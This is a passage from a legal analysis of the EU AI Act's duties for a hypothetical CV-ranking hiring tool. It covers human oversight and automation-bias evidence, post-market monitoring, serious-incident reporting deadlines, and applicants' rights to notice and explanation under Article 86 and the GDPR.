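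Walter (2023) made a similar argument about the AI Act while it was still a proposal. A policy brief by Walter recommended relying on human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* acknowledges that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. This is a good reason to test each arrangement instead of assuming that oversight will work or fail.

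Defenders of human oversight can reply that the experiments mostly tested untrained people who had little time and no support. Better arrangements might improve results, but the evidence for them varies.

**Training and expertise** seem to help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors still gave wrong answers in 66% of cases where an AI had labelled a question wrongly, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. In Wilson and colleagues' study, participants who first took a test of unconscious associations made choices up to 13% less in line with stereotypes, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers and showing them confidence scores as inconsistent.

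The reviewer's attitude may also matter. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. This does not show that training recruiters to be sceptical would bring the same benefit.

Explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more. When Mishra and colleagues added explanations, participants followed correct advice more often (75% of the time, up from 70%) but caught no more of the wrong advice (38%, compared with 40% without explanations, a difference that could be due to chance). Decisions improved overall because the AI was usually right.

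Another version of the screen showed two separate AI assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. With this version, participants caught 36% of errors instead of 42%. They followed the advice more when the two assessments agreed, even though the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. A CV tool that displays separate green ticks for "skills" and "experience" could mislead a recruiter in the same way.

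**Having reviewers decide before they see the output** is more promising. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements by people and AI improves accuracy compared with giving people the AI's advice. Seeing the output early can also stop people from admitting uncertainty. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying participants for accuracy only partly restored these answers. A recruiter who is unsure about an applicant should refer the case or invite the applicant to an interview, but a precise-looking score may discourage both.

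However, hiding the AI's answers also removes the benefit of its correct ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 difficult questions. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, with no significant gain when it was wrong. People who worked through parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers showed less sign of over-reliance but lost this benefit. An employer that made its recruiter read all 400 CVs before opening the ranking would lose most of the time the tool was meant to save. It could instead have the recruiter read only a sample of the CVs first.

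**Sampling audits** have little direct experimental support, so the case for them rests mainly on arithmetic. If the employer draws 40 of the 400 rankings at random, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20 wrong ones, but a reviewer still has to recognise it. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors they see would find at least one in 46% of such audits, and a reviewer who catches 70% would do so in 77%. Audits work best when the errors share a cause. If the tool cannot read second pages, finding one case like applicant 217's is enough to prompt a search for the others.

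**Oversight by institutions** responds most directly to Green's critique. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend replacing reliance on individual overseers with an integrated system that monitors outcomes and reviews overrides. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes how this could work for a tool that evaluates job interviews. Overseers would check individual applicants and also whether the tool works properly for groups, since they may miss errors in single cases when there are many applicants and little time.

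Checks that compare groups need enough people in each group. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an employer that invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which could count as unfair under the provider's definition, yet inviting one more woman would remove the difference. With 200 women and 200 men, the same rates would mean 60 and 80 invitations, and chance would be a much less likely explanation. Even then, somebody in the organisation has to decide whether the difference is unfair. It is sensible to infer from the failures of individuals that institutional oversight of this kind prevents more harm than a careful individual does, but nobody seems to have tested this.

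### What an employer can show

Article 26(2) does not set a minimum share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. But the experiments suggest that a training certificate, a warning about automation bias and an override button are not enough to show that an employer's oversight is effective, because people with some or all of these still passed on the AI's errors.

The planted-error test recommended by the EDPS is better evidence, provided the employer also counts how many good rankings the recruiter overturns. If the recruiter catches seven errors in ten test CVs, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the employer should combine the results of several rounds. It should also keep testing over time, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations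 and then gradually returned to their previous habits.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for checking compliance with Article 14, including whether more than one person oversees each case. A second reviewer can help, but two recruiters who see the same AI ranking may make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced them all. The second recruiter should therefore read the CV without seeing the AI's score.

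An employer can rarely prove that the tool did not sway a particular decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes this as hard to establish even in a later investigation. Error rates, group outcomes and comparisons with blind readings are easier to measure, and an authority can check them. A poor result is not automatically a breach. But if an employer finds that its recruiter catches 30% of planted errors, and then uses the same tool and review for the next 400 applicants, it will struggle to argue that it gave the recruiter the "necessary support".

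## Monitoring a system in use and reporting serious incidents

The AI Act's duties continue after a high-risk system goes into use. In the invented example, the employer must monitor its CV-ranking tool and pass relevant information to the vendor. The vendor must gather information about the tool's performance, look for faults and correct them. If the tool may be endangering people's rights, or has led to a breach of them, both companies may also have to inform an authority.

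### How information travels between employer and vendor

Article 26(5) requires the employer, as deployer, to monitor the tool on the basis of the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the vendor. If the instructions require comparing men's and women's shortlisting rates after each round, an employer that skips the comparison is in breach. If the instructions don't include this check, the employer can argue that it had no duty to make it, though doing so would still be wise.

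Article 72 requires the vendor, as provider, to run a post-market monitoring system, which includes all its work to collect and review experience from the tool's use and identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The vendor must do this "actively and systematically" throughout the tool's lifetime, in proportion to the technology and the risks. It must use the data to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements and, under Article 9(2)(c), evaluate any further risks the data reveal. If the tool does not comply with the Act, Article 20 requires the vendor to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

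Suppose several employers tell the vendor that good applicants with two-column CVs are getting low scores. The vendor discovers that the tool reads across both columns and garbles the text. The vendor adds the fault to its risk assessment, corrects the software and tells its customers which versions were affected. Results from the employers' next hiring rounds show whether the correction worked.

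The employer's reports are the weakest part of this arrangement. Article 72(2) mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires them to inform the provider only "where relevant". Neither sets a format, frequency or minimum content, so a vendor that wants figures from every round should ask for them in the contract. Totals for each group are often enough, without names or CVs.

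### The monitoring plan

The vendor must base its monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt, by 2 February 2026, a binding template with a list of the elements the plan must include. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. The plan is still compulsory, but a vendor may organise it differently from the template.

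This helps a small vendor whose product does not fit a standard form. It also makes a poor plan harder to challenge, because an authority can no longer point to a missing item on a binding list. A plan that promised only to "review customer feedback regularly" would probably still fail, because waiting for complaints is not active or systematic. A useful plan for the CV tool would specify which figures employers send after each round, how large a gap between groups prompts an investigation, and who can decide to withdraw the tool.

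### Interaction with other AI systems

Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems (Article 72(2)). Suppose the employer uses another firm's converter to prepare CVs for the ranking tool. The converter drops the dates of part-time jobs, and the ranking tool treats the missing dates as unemployment. Each product may have passed its own provider's tests, but together they disadvantage part-time workers. The ranking vendor can find the problem only if it knows which converters its customers use.

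Applicants may use AI too. If the tool gives higher scores to a chat assistant's polished phrasing, people who write their own CVs lose places. Article 72 does not specify whether the other AI system must be connected to the vendor's product or belong to the deployer. A broad reading fits the purpose of monitoring better, because these applicants lose places either way. The vendor cannot test every assistant, but it could reasonably test a few common ones.

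### Three situations, three duties

Article 26(5) distinguishes three situations:

| What the employer knows | Whom it must tell | May it keep using the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Something relevant to the tool's performance | The vendor | Yes |
| Reason to consider that the tool, used as instructed, may present a risk | The vendor or distributor, and the market surveillance authority, without undue delay | No |
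| A serious incident has happened | Immediately, the vendor first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Usually not, because the tool will normally also present a risk |

One applicant's misread forklift licence is ordinary information for the vendor. "Risk" has a narrower meaning, which Article 79(1) takes from EU product safety law: a potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A pattern of unexplained low scores for women could meet that test. The employer needs a reason for its concern but not proof. The Act does not specify when the employer may start using the tool again, though it would be sensible to wait until the vendor has corrected the fault or shown that the concern was unfounded.

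The duty to suspend use applies to risks that arise when the employer follows the instructions. An employer that runs Polish warehouse CVs through a tool the vendor tested only on German office CVs must first stop this misuse. It should still tell the vendor, because the vendor's risk management has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The standard of knowledge also differs. An employer can "have reason to consider" that there is a risk even if it ignored the signs, but it must report a serious incident only once it has "identified" one. So an employer that never compares outcomes may breach its monitoring duty without having to report an incident. This makes the vendor's monitoring instructions especially important, because a specific instruction is much harder to ignore than a general duty.

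### Who reports, and how quickly

The provider has the main duty to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, it must report them to the market surveillance authority of the member state where they occurred.

| Serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

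These are outer limits. In the ordinary case, the vendor must report immediately after establishing that the tool caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The reference to the deployer is better read as covering cases in which the deployer has to make the report itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) supports this reading, because it counts the provider's time from the provider's own awareness. On the other reading, the deployer's knowledge could start the provider's 15 days before the provider has heard of the incident.

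The employer must tell the vendor "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. If the employer cannot reach the vendor, Article 73 applies to the employer with the necessary adjustments. Under the draft, a vendor counts as unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

That is a short time for a small vendor with no weekend staff. An employer that writes to the vendor on Saturday morning could be responsible for the vendor's reporting duties on Sunday. The employer could report the incident, stop using the tool and preserve its records, but it could not inspect or repair the vendor's software. The words "with the necessary adjustments" should therefore limit its investigation to what it can examine. An emergency contact in the contract would avoid most of the problem.

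After reporting, the vendor must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission lists software updates, overwritten training data and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. A vendor that updates its tool every week should save an untouched copy of the faulty version before installing the next one.

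### When discrimination becomes a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". The last of these matters most for hiring because EU equality law contains such obligations, including the ban on sex and race discrimination in recruitment.

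If the tool caused the employer to reject applicant 217 because of her ethnic origin, the vendor would have to report that single rejection under a literal reading of the definition. The European Commission reads the definition more narrowly. In its draft, only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale" are reportable. The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, and a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

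The Commission argues that the reporting duty applies only to *serious* incidents and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The second argument is persuasive. EU data protection law also protects a fundamental right, so a literal reading of the definition could make a minor privacy breach a serious incident.

The wording of the Act supports the opposite reading. Every other harm in the definition is either described as "serious" or serious in itself, like death, while the fundamental rights harm has no such qualification. The draft guidance also quotes the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the law protecting them. The EU legislature left that word out. Requiring some gravity is defensible, but the text gives less support for requiring "large scale", and a court could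 reject that requirement even if the final guidance keeps it.

The draft does not define "large scale" either. Eighteen women losing a place on one shortlist may not qualify, but the same fault in 200 companies' recruitment almost certainly does. An employer usually sees only its own applicants, so it may be unable to tell whether the fault is widespread enough to report. The vendor can find out by asking its other customers.

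The draft's definitions also do not clearly cover discrimination by a tool that performs as documented. They describe an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. A tool trained on a company's past hires may favour men because it has learned the old pattern well, and could still reach the accuracy stated in its documentation. The Commission's recruitment examples suggest that it would treat this as an incident. That is sensible, because a vendor that sells a tool for lawful recruitment does not intend it to discriminate, so discrimination is a departure from how the tool should work.

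A hiring tool can cause a serious incident even when a recruiter is involved. The European Commission accepts indirect causes, such as a tool that rejects qualified candidates because of their gender when the employer considers only those who pass. It excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors. If the tool ranks women highly and a prejudiced recruiter passes them over, the recruiter is responsible for the discrimination and the vendor does not have to report it.

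### Who decides

The employer and the vendor decide first, because they have to report before any court could rule. A reasonable likelihood that the tool caused the infringement is enough to start the vendor's reporting process, even without a finding of discrimination. The market surveillance authority then assesses the report and must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Under Article 77, such a body can obtain the documents it needs through the authority. If the documents are not enough, it can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool. Only a court can finally decide whether the employer discriminated.

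Article 73 does not prevent a rejected applicant from using a report as evidence. This gives companies a reason to wait until they are certain before reporting, which a short deadline is meant to discourage. A careful report can say that the tool probably caused a difference in treatment and that the company is still investigating whether the difference was unlawful.

Companies still appear to have no final guidance on these questions, although Article 73(7) required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission held a consultation on a draft from 26 September to 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. After the Omnibus, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft on its web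 page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The same page says the reporting duty for recruitment systems starts on 2 December 2027, although the wording of Article 113 suggests an earlier date.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism of the definition's vague terms. The draft addresses some of this criticism, but several of its lists end in an unfilled placeholder, including the list of circumstances in which a deployer cannot reach a provider.

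### Thirty per cent of men and 18 per cent of women

Suppose that in August 2029 the invented employer uses the tool for another warehouse post. Of the 400 applicants, 250 are men and 150 are women. The tool shortlists 75 men (30%) and 27 women (18%), and the employer rejects everyone else on Friday 31 August.

The gap is 12 percentage points, and women's shortlisting rate is 60% of men's. At the men's rate, the tool would have shortlisted 45 women, or 18 more than it did. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 80% is a warning sign of discrimination, but EU law has no fixed threshold.

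If the tool were equally likely to shortlist a man or a woman, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one round in 100. But an employer that compares results by sex, age and origin in every round will eventually find a large gap by chance, so it should check whether the gap recurs in later rounds.

Qualifications could explain the whole difference. Suppose the job requires a forklift licence, which 125 of the men and 45 of the women have. If the tool shortlists 60% of the licence holders of each sex and nobody else, it shortlists 75 men and 27 women. In that case it treats equally qualified men and women alike, and the difference is not a sign of a fault.

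The employer could still have a legal problem, because a neutral requirement that puts women at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer can easily do so if the job involves driving a forklift every day, but will find it difficult if the requirement was copied from an old advertisement. In the second case, the tool has correctly applied the employer's unlawful rule. It is doubtful that this counts as an incident of the AI system, but the employer should change the rule either way.

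Now suppose half of each group has a licence. The tool has shortlisted 75 of 125 qualified men (60%) but only 27 of 75 qualified women (36%), so the licence no longer explains the gap, and the employer needs to find out what does. It could compare applicants with similar experience, check whether the tool failed to read some CVs, and have a recruiter read a sample without seeing the scores. The vendor can change one feature of a CV at a time and score it again. If removing a career break raises a woman's score sharply, the break is probably part of the cause.

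### The duties day by day

In this second version, the employer and the vendor investigate during September 2029:

| Date | What they find | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 3 September | The employer notices the gap | Tell the vendor and look for the cause |
| Wednesday 5 September | Licences do not explain the gap, and a sample of CVs suggests that the tool marks down career breaks | The employer stops using the tool and informs the vendor and the authority; the vendor investigates and informs the authority |
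| Tuesday 11 September | The vendor confirms the cause and finds the same pattern at other companies | The vendor reports a serious incident; the employer notifies the vendor, then any distributor and the authority, by 12 September under the draft |
| Thursday 20 September | | The vendor's 15 days end, if they began on 5 September |
| Wednesday 26 September | | The vendor's 15 days end, if they began on 11 September |

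On 3 September, the employer has a figure that needs an explanation. Telling the vendor is enough for now, provided the employer investigates promptly. The employer should also keep the round's logs from being deleted, because it will need them later.

The findings of 5 September give the employer reason to suspect a risk. It must suspend the tool in every round, not just those for warehouse jobs, unless it can show that the fault affects only those rounds. Article 20(2) separately requires the vendor to investigate immediately, together with the employer, and to inform the authority. The authority therefore learns about the tool before anyone has decided whether there was a serious incident. These duties have no "large scale" test, so an authority could learn of a smaller case of discrimination even if the Commission's narrow definition remains in place.

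The vendor arguably became "aware" either on 5 September, when it knew about a suspicious gap, or on 11 September, when it confirmed the cause. It can avoid a dispute by counting from 5 September and sending an incomplete report if necessary.

The two-day limit may apply instead, because the vendor has found the same pattern at other companies. A "widespread infringement" must, broadly, either harm the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company responsible is based, or occur at the same time in at least three member states. If the other companies are in France, Poland and Spain, the tool could qualify. However, the European Commission's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions, none of which resembles equal treatment in hiring. The vendor would be safest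 to report by 13 September, two days after discovering the pattern.

If the vendor reports on 13 September, the authority has until 20 September to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission immediately. Meanwhile, the vendor corrects the tool and informs other employers that use it.

If the employer had compared the groups before sending rejections, it could have reread the women's CVs and corrected the shortlist. The tool would still have presented a risk, but the employer might have prevented the infringement that makes an incident serious. By September, 123 women have received rejections, and neither Article 20 nor Article 73 requires anyone to reopen their applications.

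### Banks and insurers

A financial institution such as a bank or insurer is treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) if it complies with the internal governance rules it already has to follow. The exemption refers only to "the monitoring obligation", so the better reading is that the institution must still suspend a risky system and report serious incidents.

The exemption depends on who the deployer is, not on what the system does. Read literally, it covers a bank's CV-ranking tool as well as its credit model, although financial governance rules may barely address fair recruitment. Article 74(6) is more precise about supervision, as it has the financial supervisor enforce the AI Act where the system is directly connected with financial services. An ordinary market surveillance authority would therefore normally supervise the bank's use of the CV tool.

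A bank that builds its own credit model is also a provider. It may integrate the monitoring plan into its existing procedures if they give equivalent protection (Article 72(4)). It can meet most of the Act's quality management requirements by following financial governance rules, but not those on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

Article 73(9) limits what some providers must report under the AI Act. If other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them, they must report only infringements of fundamental rights duties. The European Commission applies this limit to financial firms covered by the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires them to report major IT incidents. The limit makes little difference to reporting when AI influences decisions about people, because discrimination remains reportable. The draft's examples are a credit model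 that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods, and a risk tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums.

### Systems under the AI Office

Article 75(1a), which the Omnibus added, requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority if the AI Office supervises its tool. The AI Office might supervise the tool if the vendor had also built the underlying general-purpose model. The deadlines are the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents the change as part of stronger central enforcement.

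The employer remains under national supervision, so it would notify its own country's authority. If the employer is in Poland and the vendor is in Ireland, the employer informs the Polish authority, which must notify the Commission. The AI Office is part of the Commission. The vendor informs the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to the authority in Ireland, the vendor's country. Article 75(1a) does not require the AI Office to send it to Poland, where the women were rejected. General duties of cooperation may fill this gap, but the Polish authority could at first have only the employer's account.

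Penalties also depend on who supervises the provider. For providers under the AI Office's supervision, breaches of Articles 72 and 73 carry the same maximum fine as breaches of Article 26. Other providers face whatever penalties their member state has set, so two providers that hide the same fault could face very different fines.

### Do companies share what they find?

There seems to be no direct evidence on how well deployers and providers of hiring tools share monitoring data. There also appear to be no figures on reports under Article 73, which is unsurprising while its application to these tools is in doubt. The debate so far has mostly been about what must be reported. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may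 not be.

There are good reasons to expect employers and vendors to share too little. An employer that reports a gap between men and women creates a document that an applicant could use against it, while most of the benefit goes to the vendor's other customers. A vendor that asks for such figures may have to correct or withdraw its own product. The Act's fines give both a reason to comply, but an authority will find it hard to detect that nobody has compared the results for men and women.

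The effect of not sharing data is easier to estimate. Suppose ten employers each receive applications from 50 men and 50 women, and the tool shortlists 15 of the men and nine of the women each time. The rates are again 30% and 18%. In one round, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so each employer could reasonably dismiss it. Across all ten rounds, the tool shortlists 150 of 500 men and 90 of 500 women, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 50,000 times. A vendor with the combined data could treat chance as an unlikely explanation, but would still have to check whether qualifications explained the gap.

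## What people affected must be told

Incident reports go to vendors and authorities, so the 400 applicants in the invented example may never see one. Under separate duties, the employer must tell its workers about the CV-ranking tool before using it, tell applicants that the tool is helping to decide about them, and explain some decisions to people who ask.

### Workers and their representatives

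Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives about a high-risk AI system before putting it into service or using it at the workplace. The European Commission's plain summary of the article leaves out this timing.

Most of the 400 applicants are not the employer's workers, so this duty does not cover them. If 12 of them already work for the company, they are affected workers because the tool will rank them. The recruiter normally only uses the tool, but becomes subject to it if the employer also uses it to measure how fast the recruiter works. Monitoring workers' performance is itself a use listed in Annex III.

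The employer has to inform workers but does not need their consent. National law or a collective agreement may demand more.

### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Which AI systems need a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 depends on who deploys them. Public bodies, such as city councils, and private companies that provide public services, such as private hospitals, must assess every Annex III system before first using it, except those for critical infrastructure. Other deployers must assess only systems for credit scoring, or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A city council must therefore assess a CV-ranking tool, but a private manufacturer using the same tool does not have to. A bank must assess its credit-scoring model but not its CV tool. Read literally, Article 27 also requires a private hospital to assess a CV tool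 it uses to hire a gardener, because the duty depends on the services the hospital provides, not on the vacancy.

The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the risks to them, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if those risks occur, including how people can complain. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

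The Omnibus made it easier to avoid duplicate work. The original Article 27 said the assessment "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a deployer may now copy or refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment.

Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment, but gives applicants no right to see them. The hypothetical employer will probably still need a data protection impact assessment, because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on those evaluations. It does not have to show applicants that assessment either.

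### Telling applicants about the tool

Article 26(11) requires the employer to inform applicants, successful or not, that the tool is used in decisions about them, even if it only assists those decisions. The article does not specify when or how to tell them.

Under Recital 93 of the Act, the notice should also cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The recital is not binding, but it supports the advice in *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses that the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote for an Austrian ministry. The manual recommends notifying people as early as possible, ideally when collecting their data, and mentioning the right to an explanation again in the decision letter.

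The employer could put this notice on its application form:

> We use an AI tool to score and rank CVs for this post. A recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to invite to an interview. If we reject you, you can ask us to explain the tool's role and the main elements of our decision.

Waiting until the rejection letter to tell applicants about the tool is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the duty, because applicants who know beforehand can upload a simpler CV or ask whether the tool can read theirs. Relying on a sentence deep in a privacy policy is also risky, since the employer must inform applicants, not merely publish the information.

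### When Article 86 gives a right to an explanation

The Omnibus did not change Article 86, as the Commission's consolidated text shows (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right to an explanation under that article depends on several conditions. Applicant 217, whom the employer rejected after the tool failed to read the second page of her CV, appears to meet them all.

**The deployer must have taken a decision.** The employer did so when it rejected her, and this would be true even if the tool had sent the email. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center also counts preliminary decisions that are essential to the final one.

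**The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III**, other than one for critical infrastructure. Article 86 does not say "mainly" based, although recital 171 does, as does *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC. The Austrian manual requires only that the output be relevant to the decision and more than subordinate. The manual's reading is better because a recital cannot add a condition to the article, but an employer whose recruiter gave the score a little weight could still dispute that reading.

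**The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way.** Rejecting an outside applicant does not usually change her legal position, but losing the chance of a job affects her significantly.

**The person must consider that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights.** This condition depends on their own view, and they do not have to prove discrimination. Whether the decision affects them significantly is judged objectively. Under the Austrian manual, their request should say how the decision affects them, unless this is obvious.

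If the conditions are met, the employer must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions to this right.

Article 86 sets no deadline for the request or the reply. The manual suggests applying the GDPR's one-month limit to replies, which is sensible because applicants will often rely on both laws in the same letter. If applicant 217 writes in month eight, the employer may already have deleted the log it needs to answer her, and nothing in Article 86 excuses it for that reason.

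### The Court's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had already said, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that a trade secret protected it from saying more. An Austrian court found its explanation inadequate in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing that decision considered that the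 company had done enough.

CK challenged the city's refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had reason to doubt the company's account, because the score the company had given CK showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had led to her rejection.

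The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it had used and to contest the decision. The complexity of the process did not excuse the company from explaining it. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

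A company has no general right to withhold information because it contains trade secrets. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the authority or court must balance the competing interests case by case, so EU law did not allow an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

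### Which law applies to which applicant

Under Article 86(3), the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide that right, apparently to avoid overlapping duties to explain the same decision.

| | Article 86 of the AI Act | Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The deployer | The controller |
| Systems covered | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any automated processing of personal data, whether or not it involves AI |
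| Human involvement | A person may take the decision | No meaningful human involvement before the decision |
| What the person learns | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The logic actually applied, and the significance and expected consequences |
| Time to answer | Not stated | Normally one month |
| Maximum fine | Set by each member state | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

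One recruitment round can involve both rights. Nobody opened applicant 217's CV, so the ranking effectively decided her case, and under the Court's *SCHUFA* judgment the GDPR right probably applies. The tool might rank another applicant 30th, and the recruiter might read his CV carefully but reject him partly because of his score. The recruiter would have made that decision, so this applicant would have to rely on Article 86.

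According to BEUC, Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center says the relationship is unclear and advises companies to assume that both apply. The words "to the extent" support a position between these views, in which Article 86 still covers anything the GDPR explanation leaves out, such as a human step outside the "logic" of the automated processing. The employer can avoid the problem by sending one answer that satisfies both laws.

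An applicant can also ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include their score. This ordinary right of access applies whether or not the decision was automated.

### A poor explanation and a good one

Applicant 217 asks why the employer rejected her. This reply would not be enough:

> An AI tool supported our selection by comparing your CV with the job requirements. It gives equal weight to experience, skills and qualifications. A recruiter made the final decision. We cannot say more because the tool's method is a trade secret.

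The word "supported" hides that the ranking decided the outcome, and the sentence about the recruiter implies a review that never took place. The reply leaves out which facts about her affected the outcome. It also uses trade secrecy as a reason to refuse any further explanation, which the Court does not allow under the GDPR.

A sufficient reply could read:

> An AI tool compared 400 CVs with the job description. It gave yours 41 points out of 100 and ranked it 212th. Our recruiter read the 40 highest-ranked CVs and rejected the other applicants without opening their CVs, so the ranking decided your application. The score depended mainly on warehouse experience, then on a forklift licence. The tool could not read page 2 of your CV, where you list your experience, so it gave you no points for that experience. When we scored your CV again with that page readable, it received 78 points. The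 40th applicant had 74. You can complain to the market surveillance authority or the data protection authority.

This reply tells her what went wrong and gives her a basis for challenging the decision, without including a formula. The second score goes beyond what the law clearly requires, since the Court described such comparisons as one possible way to explain a result. Including contact details for complaints is also good practice, but Article 86 does not expressly require it.

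Suppose the recruiter instead opens her CV only after receiving the request, notices that she has no forklift licence, and gives that as the reason. That explanation is false even if she has no licence, because nobody considered this when rejecting her. The employer may assess her application again, but it should tell her that this is a new assessment.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act does not include a right to a new decision, though the GDPR may let the affected person demand human intervention and contest the result.

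### When the vendor gives no reasons

The vendor may refuse to say why the tool gave applicant 217 only 41 points, or may not know. The employer still owes her an explanation, because Article 86 puts that duty on the deployer and makes no exception for deployers that lack information. The employer can at least tell her that it read 40 CVs, did not open hers and let the ranking decide. That explains the tool's role but not why she scored so low.

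The employer can investigate this by changing one part of the CV at a time and scoring it again. If the score nearly doubles when the missing experience is added in plain text, the employer has learned something useful without seeing the vendor's code. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center accepts that nobody can fully explain every parameter of a complex model, and asks whether the person can use the explanation to exercise their rights. By that test, telling the applicant about the unread page is far more useful than describing the model's internal weights.

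Under Article 13, the vendor's instructions must help deployers interpret the system's output and, where applicable, describe the system's capabilities for helping to explain that output. This does not clearly entitle the employer to reasons for one person's score. The GDPR helps more, because if the vendor processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, their contract must require the vendor to assist with access requests. For explanations that fall only under Article 86, the employer should negotiate a similar clause before buying the tool.

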